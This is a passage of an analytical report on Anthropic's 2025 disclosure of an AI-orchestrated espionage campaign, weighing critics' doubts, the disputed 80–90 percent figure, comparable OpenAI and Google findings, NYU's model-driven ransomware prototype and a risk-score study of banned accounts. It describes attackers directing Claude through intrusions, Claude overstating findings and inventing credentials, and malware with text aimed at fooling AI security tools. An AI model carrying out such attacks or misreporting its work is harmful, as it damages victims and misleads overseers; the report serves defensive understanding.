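China rejected the accusation at the foreign ministry's daily briefing on 14 November, after a Bloomberg reporter raised it and wrongly described the campaign as an attack on Anthropic itself. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin was not familiar with the specifics. Lin called such accusations groundless, said that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law, and rejected "smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". The Star's headline that China refuted the claim is too strong, since Lin offered nothing to contradict it. Lin's complaint about missing evidence was a fair criticism of the report, but it was also a stock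 reply that China would probably have given whatever Anthropic had published.

MITRE describes the attackers more cautiously than Anthropic did at first, calling them a "likely China nexus" group, which implies a link to China without specifying who gave the orders. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report refers to "a suspected state-sponsored campaign". This probably doesn't mean the company has become less confident, because it applies "suspected" to state-sponsored groups throughout that report. Graham went further than Anthropic's original wording when he told Congress that the Chinese Communist Party had sponsored the group.

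Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at the network equipment company Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model when they could build something in-house. Saade suggested that they had wanted Anthropic to catch them and publicise it, to show Washington what they could do.

Graham offered the simpler explanation that the group used Claude because American models were the best available. He credited this to US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. That argument suited his employer, Anthropic, which wanted to keep the restrictions. His explanation still fits the facts better than Saade's, because people who want to be noticed have little reason to spread their work across many accounts and route it through a private network that hides its origin.

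## How much did the AI do, and can the claims be checked?

Most coverage of the espionage campaign repeated the figure that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, but Anthropic did not always apply it to the same work. Its full report applied the figure to "all tactical work", meaning the hands-on steps of breaking in, moving around and taking data. Its news page applied it to "the campaign", which should also include choosing the targets and building the software. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted the difference and said it was unclear whether the company meant anything by it.

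Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's misuse testing, gave two more versions of the claim to Congress, both in the hearing record of the House Committee on Homeland Security. In his written statement he applied the figure to the campaign's "tasks", but in his spoken remarks he applied it to work that "previously required humans to do". The spoken version compares Claude with hackers at some earlier time, and it is unclear how much of the work their scripts already did.

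The full report's wording is the most plausible. People picked the targets, wrote the orchestration framework and approved the main steps, so Claude did 90% of the whole campaign only if those jobs count for very little.

### Working out the share

Anthropic inferred the figure from the operation's speed, request volume and pattern of activity. It wrote that the speed "proves" the AI was working on its own and not just assisting someone at a keyboard. The speed does show that nobody typed each request, but an ordinary script can also send several requests a second, so speed alone cannot show whether Claude or the code around it chose the next step. Speed also isn't enough to calculate a percentage, which requires deciding what counts as a unit of work, and Anthropic did not say what it had counted.

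The two timed examples in the full report allow a rough check. In one, Claude takes one to four hours to find a flaw and break in, and the operator spends two to ten minutes on review and approval. The human share of the working time is therefore between 0.8 percent (2 minutes out of 242) and 14.3 percent (10 minutes out of 70). In the other, Claude takes two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the operator spends five to twenty minutes, which is a human share of 1.4 to 14.3 percent. Across both examples, Claude supplied about 86 to 99 percent of the working time.

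The extremes are unlikely, because operators usually have more to read after a longer job. If short jobs went with short reviews and long jobs with long ones, the human share of the time was only 3 to 5 percent. Anthropic put the operators' part at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". Operators would have had to spend between 20 minutes and two and a half hours on each target to reach that share, but the two examples combined account for only 7 to 30 minutes. Either the operators did other work that the examples leave out, or Anthropic measured effort by something other than time.

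Anthropic may have been counting steps. The break-in example lists fourteen actions by Claude and two by the operator, so Claude's share is 88 percent. The database example lists nine and two, so its share is 82 percent. Both figures fall inside Anthropic's range, and Graham did speak of "tasks". The match could be a coincidence, though, and a count of steps depends on how finely the work is divided. Anthropic listed scanning a target and cataloguing its services as separate actions, but one run of a scanning program can do both.

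None of these figures includes the human work of building the framework, which Jacob Klein described to CyberScoop as the hardest part. Anthropic has not said how long it took. If one programmer needed four weeks, or 160 hours, and all thirty attacks ran through both examples in full, Claude would have worked 90 to 300 hours and people about 164 to 175, which is 35 to 66 percent of the total hours. If the group used the same framework against 300 targets, the human share would fall to between 6 and 26 percent.

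| What is counted | Claude's share | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Working time in the two examples | 86–99% | 1–14% |
| Steps listed in the two examples | 82–88% | 12–18% |
| Working time plus 160 hours of building, 30 targets | 34–65% | 35–66% |
| Working time plus 160 hours of building, 300 targets | 74–94% | 6–26% |

The 160 hours are only an assumption, and most of the real attacks failed, probably before Claude had worked all the assumed hours. But whatever the exact number, the human share of the work shrinks with each new target, because a group builds its framework only once. Anthropic's figure therefore describes the human effort in an additional attack fairly well, but it is a poor measure of the effort in the first.

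Hours are also a poor measure of difficulty. An hour Claude spends waiting for a scanner to finish counts as an hour of Claude's work, while an experienced spy might need only two minutes to see that a supposed discovery is worthless. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90 percent figure because chaining the phases of an attack together without human checks remains hard. She thought the AI orchestrated the operation under human direction.

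Anthropic's full report describes a similar arrangement, in which a person approves the move from one phase to the next. Much of the disagreement is about what to call this. In its announcement, Anthropic described a cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls the operation "AI-assisted" and "partially autonomous", which is a more modest and better description.

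### One operator for ten people

Klein and Graham both said Claude did the work of about ten people. Graham supported this only with the 80 to 90 percent figure, so the two numbers may be the same claim.

If an operator does a tenth of the work and Claude does the rest, the whole job equals the work of ten such operators, so the estimate of ten matches the top of Anthropic's range. At the bottom of the range, the operator does a fifth of the work and the estimate falls to five. The calculation also assumes that a percentage of steps or requests is the same percentage of human labour, which nobody has shown.

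The timed examples point to a larger number. If the operator needed 7 to 30 minutes for every 3 to 10 hours of Claude's work, one person could have supervised twenty or more copies of Claude at once. But Claude's results were often unreliable, which would have made them harder to supervise. The estimate also leaves out the quality of the work. A ten-person team of trained hackers would have made fewer mistakes and might have got into more than a handful of the thirty targets.

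The figure also doesn't measure how much Claude added to what the group could already do. A state-sponsored group without Claude would still have had scripts, scanners and probably its own programmers, and Anthropic did not estimate how many targets such a group could have handled. Anthropic also did not say how long the operators worked, and doing the work of ten people for a week is a smaller achievement than doing it for months. The claim that one operator could cover many more targets than before is reasonable, but the specific figure of ten deserves little weight.

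### No public traces

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise and that its report contained no intelligence anyone could act on. Other specialists agreed. Jeremy Kirk of the threat intelligence company Intel 471 told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that the report was "odd" because it had none of the usual parts of such a document. He wanted to hear from one of the thirty targets.

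A security specialist who writes as djnn listed the details missing from Anthropic's report, in a post that the technology news site The Stack quoted at length. Such reports usually give the internet domains linked to a campaign, the fingerprints of malicious files, the dates and origins of any phishing emails, the tools used and advice for defenders. Anthropic named none of the group's hacking programs and gave defenders no way to recognise an AI agent in their networks.

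The Stack contrasted this with a report that the security company Volexity had published five weeks earlier about another group it believed was linked to China. Volexity included indicators, and it was highly confident that the group used AI models because of the pace and variety of its campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. Volexity had to infer the AI's role from the attack it examined, while Anthropic could watch the AI but saw the victims' networks mostly through what Claude reported.

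Klein replied that Anthropic was sharing its indicators privately and had not wanted to release them publicly. CyberScoop quoted no reason for this, though possible reasons include protecting victims and concealing how the company detects abuse. Private sharing may well have helped the recipients, but it left independent researchers with nothing to test.

This is the most serious criticism specialists made in November, because it concerns whether the intrusions happened at all. If Anthropic had published addresses or file fingerprints, a company that found them in its logs could have confirmed that somebody had attacked it. But those traces would not have shown whether the 80 to 90 percent figure was right, because a server log records that a request arrived and when, but not whether a person, a script or Claude wrote it.

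Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures, and to know how often people had to step in. Readers could use such records to check the figure. Publishing them in full would also help the next attacker, so there is good reason to hold some of them back. But Anthropic could have published a count of human interventions and an error rate without helping attackers.

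### Methods that older tools might match

Beaumont also objected that the techniques were "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Jonathan Allon, a vice president at the security company Palo Alto Networks, told Information Age that his colleagues saw such attacks every day. Easterly wrote that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which tasks ordinary tools would have done just as well. Mitrokotsa thought existing frameworks and scripts could produce similar gains.

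Anthropic had already acknowledged that most of the tools were ordinary, and said the novelty was in how Claude combined them. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, took the same view in Live Science. He called the attacks themselves trivial and said critics who focused on them were missing the point, because the AI did most of the orchestration.

The objection is stronger for some stages of the attack than for others. Scripts have long been used to scan thousands of addresses and try stolen passwords on many machines, so Claude may have added little there beyond convenience. Anthropic also reported Claude doing two tasks that are much harder to script in advance: reading an unfamiliar company's database and judging which records an intelligence service would want, and writing attack code for a flaw that a scan had just found.

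In June 2026, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic published figures that support both sides. The group had used 30 techniques from MITRE's catalogue, spread over 13 of its 14 tactics. Dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated a medium risk had each used about as many techniques, but Anthropic gave this group the maximum risk score of 100 because of how the group linked its techniques together. The catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole attack alone, so comparing the group's techniques with the catalogue can't show whether the orchestration was new. But Anthropic designed the risk score itself, so a high score is not independent evidence.

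Beaumont tried to reproduce the attack, but he told Information Age that it did not work because of a bug that an AI model had probably introduced. It isn't clear what he ran, but he cannot have tested the group's own framework, because Anthropic had released no code. His failure is weak evidence about whether the original worked, since its builders had time to debug it.

If these critics are right, Anthropic exaggerated what AI added, but the victims still lost their data. Defenders may also have to spot attacks sooner. Tim Mitchell of the security company Sophos said in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* that there was nothing new to defend against, but much less time to spot an attack. For example, a hospital that checks its alerts every Monday is worse off if a familiar kind of attack now takes only an afternoon.

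### Whether Claude could do this for attackers

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. Speaking to the news site Ars Technica, he asked why the models gave these attackers "what they want 90% of the time" while everybody else got flattery, stonewalling and hallucinations. PC Gamer reported that Tentler wanted to see logs.

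Tentler's question confuses how much of the work Claude did, which Anthropic put at 80 to 90 percent, with how often it succeeded. An agent can carry out nearly every step of an attack and still fail, and most of these attacks did fail. Anthropic also reported that Claude invented credentials and overstated its findings, which sounds a lot like Tentler's own experience with the models. The attackers also had their framework, which someone typing into a chat window doesn't have.

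Outside evidence from 2025 indicated that models could do this kind of work. Researchers at New York University had built a similar framework earlier that year, using a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop. At the December hearing, the cybersecurity investor Michael Coates cited Stanford research in which an AI agent testing a live network did better than nine of ten professional testers. About 82 percent of the weaknesses it reported were valid. Neither result shows what happened in September, but both make it hard to argue that the reported attack was impossible.

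heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* supplies a reason for caution on the other side. Packages that let AI agents operate more than 150 security tools were already available, and they still needed a lot of human intervention and expertise. That fits a group of trained operators using Claude to do more, and does not support Anthropic's suggestion that inexperienced groups could now run large attacks like this one.

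Tentler's doubt that attackers could get such strong performance from AI now looks much less convincing. In September 2026 Anthropic described further operations, which CyberScoop reported included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. This evidence also comes from Anthropic, and many of the cases involved newer models, so it cannot prove that the 2025 account was accurate in detail.

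### A company with something to sell

Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the announcement a marketing stunt, heise online reported. Bob Rudis of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence suggested that hype was good for business. Anthropic sells Claude to companies that defend networks, and it ended its report by advising them to use AI for that purpose. An account of Claude doing the work of a team of hackers advertises the product as well as warning about it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, alleged a political motive.

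Anthropic's record gave critics some grounds for suspicion. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then its head of security, had claimed that the Claude model Opus could read source code and find complex vulnerabilities. The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that in Clinton's example the model appeared to have made up both the vulnerability and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written his post for a broad, non-expert audience.

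The news page on the espionage campaign also made Claude look more capable than the full report did. It gave a mistaken request rate, applied the 80 to 90 percent figure more broadly and described Claude's errors more mildly. Hasty summarising could explain all three differences, but random slips would be expected to go in both directions.

That is still far from inventing a campaign. The Stack also quoted Card's complaint that most organisations cannot even enforce decent passwords or install updates, so attackers ruin them with simple scripts. He was objecting to the attention given to AI, which is compatible with believing that the attack took place. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, told Live Science that parts of the story were probably overstated but that several details seemed plausible, including the need to correct Claude's hallucinations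 and the small number of successful break-ins.

Anthropic also had a good deal to lose by inventing the story. It admitted that spies had used its main product to break into government agencies, and Graham acknowledged under oath that they had done so for up to two weeks before the company noticed. It said it had notified victims and authorities, who could have contradicted a false account. A company looking only for publicity could have chosen a story that made its safeguards look better. Anthropic's commercial motive is a reason to distrust its adjectives and rounded numbers, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the basic events happened.

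### Confirmation from anyone else

No victim, government or other company appears to have publicly confirmed the campaign from its own evidence. Several official or independent sources describe it, but they take their facts from Anthropic.

The House Committee on Homeland Security's (2025) letter requesting testimony from Anthropic begins its summary of the operation with "According to Anthropic's November 2025 report". MITRE's data file for *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* cites the same report for the techniques it lists. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, still uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" in the summary of its entry on the group, *GTG-1002*.

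Congress did not learn at the December hearing which agency had examined the evidence, or whether any had. Representative Dale Strong asked what the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency could see of such incidents, and Graham said he was not familiar with the specifics. Representative Josh Brecheen wanted to thank whichever part of the department had worked with Anthropic, but Graham could not name one and offered to follow up. Graham runs model testing, not the company's dealings with government, so he may not have known.

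Google's head of security engineering, Royal Hansen, sat beside him. Anthropic had said it shared indicators with other leading AI developers, and Google has a large threat intelligence team, so Hansen was well placed to say whether anyone there had recognised the group. He referred to the campaign only as "the attack described by Anthropic". The cases he presented from Google's own investigations involved malware that calls AI models while it runs. Nobody on the committee asked him whether Google could corroborate the campaign.

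This silence is weak evidence against Anthropic. Organisations seldom announce that spies have stolen from them, intelligence agencies rarely confirm how much they know, and there is no named victim to deny the story. The silence has also left later claims unchecked. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that the group had compromised critical infrastructure as well as government targets. In November, Anthropic had said that the confirmed victims included technology corporations and government agencies, but had not mentioned critical infrastructure. Some of those technology companies may count as critical infrastructure, or investigators may have learned more, but Anthropic did not explain the addition.

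The intrusions probably happened, and Claude probably carried out most of the hands-on steps. The only evidence for either claim is Anthropic's own account, which is detailed, was given partly under oath, and includes admissions that embarrassed the company. Its exact percentage for Claude's share of the work is less trustworthy, because Anthropic never defined it and other ways of counting give very different results. A victim could settle whether the break-ins took place by publishing its logs. Settling how much of the work Claude did would require access to Anthropic's records of what the operators typed and what Claude did. An outside auditor could check those records without releasing anything useful to attackers.

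## Were the two campaigns exceptions or part of a trend?

In 2025 the two campaigns were exceptions. The hackers OpenAI and Google reported on that autumn mostly used AI to write code and phishing emails. Very few of the attackers Anthropic caught used Claude to move around inside a victim's network. But models were quickly getting better at hacking, and a study of accounts Anthropic had banned suggests that attackers were starting to use AI for riskier work. The study is weaker evidence than it looks because Anthropic chose the accounts and designed the risk score.

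### What OpenAI and Google saw

In October 2025, between Anthropic's two disclosures, OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. The report covers scammers and propagandists as well as hackers, and counts more than 40 networks that the company had shut down and reported since February 2024. OpenAI had repeatedly found such groups adding AI to their existing methods. In the hacking cases, it saw no new tactics and no sign that its models had given anyone new offensive abilities.

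In one case, a Russian-speaking developer used ChatGPT to write parts of programs for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. OpenAI said its models had not run any of the developer's tools, but it could not verify what the developer did outside its platform, including whether the code ever reached a victim. In a second case, Korean-speaking operators gave each ChatGPT account a narrow job, such as setting up a server. Their activity overlapped with a known campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in that campaign.

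The third case makes the most useful comparison with the espionage campaign. OpenAI banned Chinese-speaking users whose activity overlapped with that of a group Volexity described the same month, in a report that critics later compared with Anthropic's. Volexity had studied the attacks, whereas OpenAI could see the accounts, at least one of which was registered with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. Two companies therefore had different kinds of evidence about what seems to be the same group, which has not publicly happened with the espionage campaign. The activity was much less dramatic than in that campaign. The group used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in several languages and to repair its tools, and OpenAI judged that it was mainly after "incremental efficiency".

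On 5 November, eight days before Anthropic announced the espionage campaign, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware that comes closer to AI acting by itself, because it queries an AI model while running. Google called this "a new operational phase of AI abuse" and listed five such programs, three of which it had seen in real operations.

The list is less impressive on closer inspection. One of the three, FRUITSHELL, contains text meant to mislead security products that use AI, but Google did not describe it as using AI itself. Another, QUIETVAULT, steals software developers' access tokens and then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more secrets. The third, PROMPTSTEAL, is the most serious because the Russian state-backed group APT28 used it against Ukraine. It uses a model to generate commands that collect documents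 and details of the computer, then runs them without checking them.

No person reads PROMPTSTEAL's AI-generated commands before they run, so in a narrow sense the AI is acting. But APT28 wrote the requests in advance, and an ordinary program could contain much the same commands. Google did not report the model seeing the results or choosing what to do next, both of which Claude did in the espionage campaign.

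Hackers mostly used Gemini, Google's model, for advice. A suspected Chinese group consulted it about nearly every stage of an intrusion, including lateral movement and exfiltration, and relied on it for help with cloud systems the group did not know well. Google classed this as a productivity gain, not a new capability. The case resembles the campaign against Vietnam that Anthropic disclosed in August, in which the hackers used Claude mainly for advice and writing code.

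The next edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February 2026, covered the last three months of 2025, so its analysts had time to look for anything like the espionage campaign. They reported that state-backed hackers had not yet achieved "breakthrough capabilities" and were only beginning to show interest in agents. APT31, a Chinese group, had been testing software that connects AI models to security tools while it looked for weaknesses in American targets. Google also found a tool advertised as creating autonomous agents, but no evidence that anyone had used those capabilities in real attacks.

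Google's account suggests that attacks run by agents were still rare at the end of 2025, or that the people running them preferred Claude. It does not contradict Anthropic's account, because Google was describing what it had seen itself.

### Ransomware that writes its own code

In the summer of 2025, researchers at New York University tested how much of an attack a model could carry out (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025, *Ransomware 3.0*). They built a program that contained instructions in ordinary language in place of ransomware's usual malicious code. Once someone started the program on a victim's machine, it sent the instructions to a model and ran the code that came back. The model then read the log to see whether the code had worked, and corrected it if it had not.

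The attack had four phases, in which the model surveyed the machine, picked out valuable files, copied, encrypted or destroyed them, and wrote a ransom note. The researchers tried this on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. They prepared ten sets of files for each, with ten sensitive files hidden among a few hundred harmless ones.

Raz and colleagues used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download and run. They ran the models on their own hardware, where no AI company could monitor their use or close their account. CyberScoop's description of the experiment as using a version of ChatGPT is therefore a little misleading.

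| Step | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all files found | 98% | 98% |
| Share of sensitive files recognised | 63% | 69% |
| Runs that extracted the sensitive contents | 90–100% | 10–40% |
| Runs that copied files out (personal computer) | 50% | 70% |
| Runs that encrypted files (server) | 80% | 90% |
| Runs that destroyed files (controller) | 90% | 100% |

The two models were equally good at finding files. The larger one did better at every later step in the table except extracting the contents of the sensitive files, which it often refused to do. Its safety training therefore had some effect, but an attacker could use the smaller model instead. Both models wrote a ransom note tailored to the victim in every run. They were worst at recognising sensitive files on the industrial controller, where the smaller one found 38 percent and the larger one 48 percent. The researchers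 thought this was because files can be vital to running a machine without looking private.

Raz and colleagues described the attack as running "without human involvement", which is true only after somebody has launched it. People had fixed the order of the phases and written three options for what to do with the files. The models almost always chose the expected option, but choosing from three options is much easier than planning an intrusion.

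The experiment also began with the program already on the victim's machine. The researchers left out gaining higher privileges, hiding from security software and spreading to other computers, all of which matter in a real attack on a company. They did not compare the models with conventional ransomware, so the results do not measure how much the models add to what attackers could already do. The results do show that freely available models could handle the later part of the extortion campaign, in which Claude sorted stolen files and wrote a separate note for each victim.

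Outsiders briefly mistook the prototype for a real attack. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock, and learned two days later that the program came from NYU. Google still included PromptLock in its November list, but marked it as experimental. Anyone adding up the evidence from 2025 could easily count this project three times, as ESET's discovery, one of Google's five programs and an academic experiment.

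### How fast models improved

When Anthropic announced the espionage campaign, it said its evaluations had shown models' hacking ability doubling in six months. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what doubled. A model that goes from solving 20 percent of a set of exercises to solving 40 percent has doubled its score, but it can double it only once more. Exercises also tend to leave out defenders who notice the attack and respond.

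Academic tests from the years before the campaigns pointed in the same direction, though less clearly. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) reviews several of them. Agents had broken into vulnerable websites under controlled conditions, and teams of agents had done better at exploiting unpublished flaws. In another test, an agent using one leading model exploited a substantial share of known flaws when given their public descriptions, while the other models and conventional scanners did not. This suggests that ability can arrive suddenly with a better model instead of growing smoothly. But in CyberGym, a larger test, agents still struggled to reproduce real vulnerabilities, though they discovered some new ones.

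By mid-2026 the best models were much more capable. Guru and colleagues wrote in June that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was studying before releasing it more widely, could find and exploit software flaws almost as well as the most skilled human researchers. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first case the company had found of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believed AI had helped to develop. A zero-day exploit is code that attacks a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thought that finding it first might have prevented this.

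These results suggest that attacks like the espionage campaign were likely to become easier, but they cannot show how many attackers were using the new abilities. The best evidence of that for 2025 comes from the accounts Anthropic banned.

### What attackers used Claude for

Guru and colleagues studied 832 of the accounts Anthropic banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They kept only the accounts with enough detail to compare with MITRE's catalogue, so these are not a random sample of hackers, or even of hackers using Claude. The researchers summarized each account's activity and extracted the techniques from the summaries, which gave them 13,873 observations.

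Most of these people were using Claude to prepare for attacks. The researchers found that 574 accounts, or 69 percent, were used to build tools, and nearly all of those were used to write malware. About 65 percent were used to disguise code or files, and 55 percent to get around or disable security software.

Far fewer accounts, 54 or 6.5 percent, used Claude for lateral movement inside a victim's network, and fewer than 12 used it to work through remote login services. Lateral movement made up 0.7 percent of all observations. So both campaigns Anthropic had publicised belonged to a small minority, even among the attackers it had caught and studied most closely.

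Eighty percent of the attackers had used Claude Code, so a lack of agents did not hold the others back. Most of these attackers seem to have used it for its intended purpose, writing software.

The percentages are based on accounts, which may not correspond one-to-one with people or attacks. The group behind the espionage campaign spread its work over many accounts. Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, so it is unclear whether they counted a large group once or many times.

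### How the risk score works

Anthropic scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding three parts. The threat part, worth up to 35 points, covers the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, along with other intelligence about them. The vulnerability part, also worth up to 35, covers how much the model could contribute to the harm and how risky the product was. Coding agents and direct programming access get the most points for product risk because they can automate actions. The last 30 points are for actual or potential impact.

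Risk formulas in computer security usually multiply their parts, so a zero in any part makes the whole risk zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack missing an essential ingredient will fail. Guru and colleagues added the parts instead, because they wanted to know which users deserved attention. Suppose someone has written working malware with Claude and gets 30 points for threat and 30 for vulnerability, but 0 for impact because investigators have found no victim. Adding these scores gives 60, whereas multiplying them gives 0 even though a company would certainly want to know about this person.

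The researchers acknowledged that this choice limits the score, which measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will work. Someone who never broke into anything can still get a fairly high score. A rise in the average could therefore mean that people were attempting worse things without any more of them succeeding.

The espionage campaign could score 100 with only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers used, because none of the score's three parts gives points for the number of techniques. The maximum points for the three parts add up to exactly 100, so the group must have received full marks for each. Its score reflected a determined group's use of a coding agent to do real damage.

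Guru and colleagues described in more detail what made the group stand out. Claude ran dozens of tool operations by itself, used the passwords and keys it found to move through a victim's cloud systems, and adapted to unexpected systems. It gathered and compressed tens of thousands of a victim's internal records, a figure Anthropic had not published in November. A person then directed the final download. This supports MITRE's reading of the November report, which was that a human still decided what left the network.

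People designing a risk score would naturally check that their most alarming case scored highest, and Anthropic had already called this campaign the first of its kind.

Other results are harder to explain by the way Anthropic built the score. When the researchers removed skill from the score, they found that skill correlated only weakly with the remaining parts (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This fits the company's August 2025 claim about people with few skills.

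But Claude had graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and use of tools. An expert who gives an agent short orders may look like a beginner, and such errors would weaken any correlation with skill. The number of techniques an attacker tried also doesn't measure how well those techniques worked.

### The rise from 33 to 56 percent

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months of the study to 56 percent in the second six months. Guru and colleagues concluded that the number of attackers using AI was growing and that they were becoming more dangerous.

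The percentages support only the second half of that conclusion. A share can rise while the number of attackers stays the same or falls, and the researchers gave no half-yearly counts to support their claim about growing numbers.

The share could also have risen because Anthropic caught a different mix of accounts, and the researchers conceded that better detection might have contributed. For example, if Anthropic studied 33 accounts at medium risk or above and 67 lower-risk ones in the first half-year, then another 33 riskier accounts but only 26 lower-risk ones in the next, the riskier share would rise from 33 to 56 percent with no increase in the number of dangerous attackers. Anthropic had good reason to concentrate on serious cases after its routine screening missed the extortion campaign.

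Better models could also have raised the scores. The vulnerability part of the score depends on how much the model can contribute to the harm, and Anthropic's models improved during the year, so the same request might have scored higher in early 2026 than in spring 2025. That would be a real increase in danger, but it would come from better models rather than a change in the attackers.

The position of the line between low and medium risk also makes the result sensitive to small changes in scores. Between a third and a little over half of the accounts were above the line, so it must be near the middle of the range of scores. The average score was 46.8, and scores usually bunch around the middle, so a few extra points for every account could have moved many of them across the line.

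Attackers' requests changed much less than the scores did. Cases of using Claude to identify user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent, and cases of automated exfiltration by 6.2 percent. Tool-building fell by 12 percent and phishing by 8.6 percent. The typical attacker used Claude for 16 techniques in each half of the year. The researchers wrote that the preference for early stages over later ones had stayed stable.

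These shifts all point towards more work inside victims' networks. The researchers also saw more people with low or middling skills using Claude in live operations, which they had previously seen in a much smaller group. So there was probably a real but modest trend. The jump from 33 to 56 percent depends too much on Anthropic's choices to show how fast the trend was moving.

### What the developers could not see

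The developers' reports leave out attackers who ran open-weight models on their own computers, as the New York University researchers did. Nobody outside could notice a model being misused on a private server. PROMPTSTEAL also used an open-weight model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, but it reached the model through the hosting platform Hugging Face, probably with stolen access tokens, so somebody could in principle have noticed the misuse.

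Hackers also combine models. The Chinese-speaking group that OpenAI banned had used ChatGPT to look into automating more of its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI could not tell whether the group had gone ahead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reported in February that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. A developer might therefore see a few harmless-looking requests for code and classify an account as low risk, while the attacker uses another company's model for the break-in.

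The developers' reports almost certainly undercount the attacks, but this could distort the trend in either direction. If skilled attackers left Claude after the disclosures for models that nobody monitors, the remaining accounts would look less dangerous even as the overall danger grew. If beginners left for something cheaper, the remaining accounts would look more dangerous even if the overall danger hadn't changed.

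Investigators who start from the victims can fill part of this gap. Google can do this better than most developers because it owns Mandiant, a company that organisations hire after a break-in. Mandiant's work lets Google find malware that depends on other companies' models. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group, drawing on Mandiant's cases among other sources, reported that attackers had moved from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use. The report uses different evidence from Anthropic's study and supports the direction of its findings, but it covers a later period than most of the accounts in that study.

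### An earlier British forecast

In May 2025, before Anthropic disclosed either campaign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a forecast for the years to 2027. According to Koch's summary, the centre thought AI would almost certainly make intrusions more effective and efficient, and so more frequent and intense. It also expected attackers to exploit newly published flaws sooner. It thought that in the near term only highly capable groups were likely to get the full benefit of the most advanced AI in sophisticated operations, while a wider range of attackers would adapt commercial and open-source models to improve their capabilities.

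The espionage campaign fits the centre's division well, since a state-sponsored group with the skill to build its own orchestration framework got the most out of Claude. The extortionist, a seemingly capable but lone criminal using a commercial product, fits less clearly. Anthropic's finding that unskilled attackers used almost as many techniques as skilled ones is also slightly at odds with the division, but the objection is weakened because Anthropic hasn't shown that the unskilled attackers broke into anything.

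The two campaigns only weakly confirm the forecast that AI will make hacking more efficient, because such a forecast is hard to get wrong. The forecast is more useful for judging what was new in the disclosures. Officials and security companies already had an official warning that AI would help attackers. The disclosures showed that a commercial agent could do most of the hands-on work inside real networks, at a time when OpenAI and Google were still mostly seeing hackers ask for help with code.

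Google's findings changed during 2026. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group found no evidence that attackers were using the autonomous agents on offer. By September, Google was describing agents that had planned and carried out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. In November, the group titled the new edition of its report "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

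## What did AI developers change afterwards?

Anthropic improved its detection of hackers and said the espionage campaign was the reason. The bigger changes of 2026, such as Anthropic withholding its strongest model from the public, were mainly a response to new models' improved hacking ability. OpenAI and Google also took steps against misuse, but they cited their own test results and research on attackers as the reasons.

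Evidence that the campaigns caused a change is strongest when the developer attributed the change to them. It is weaker when only the timing fits. It is weakest when the developer documented another cause, because the campaigns may have had some influence but are not needed to explain the change.

| Change | When | Link to the 2025 campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's better classifiers and early-detection prototypes | Autumn 2025 | Developer says so |
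| OpenAI's assumption that any new model may be high-risk | December 2025 | Timing fits, but another cause documented |
| OpenAI's vetted access for defenders | February 2026 | Another cause documented |
| Anthropic's request-level blocking and verification programme | April 2026 | Another cause documented at launch; developer later drew a link |
| Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Another cause documented |
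| Anthropic's more detailed public threat reports | September 2026 | Timing fits |
| Google's AI tools for finding and repairing flaws | By December 2025 | Another cause documented |

### Better detection at Anthropic

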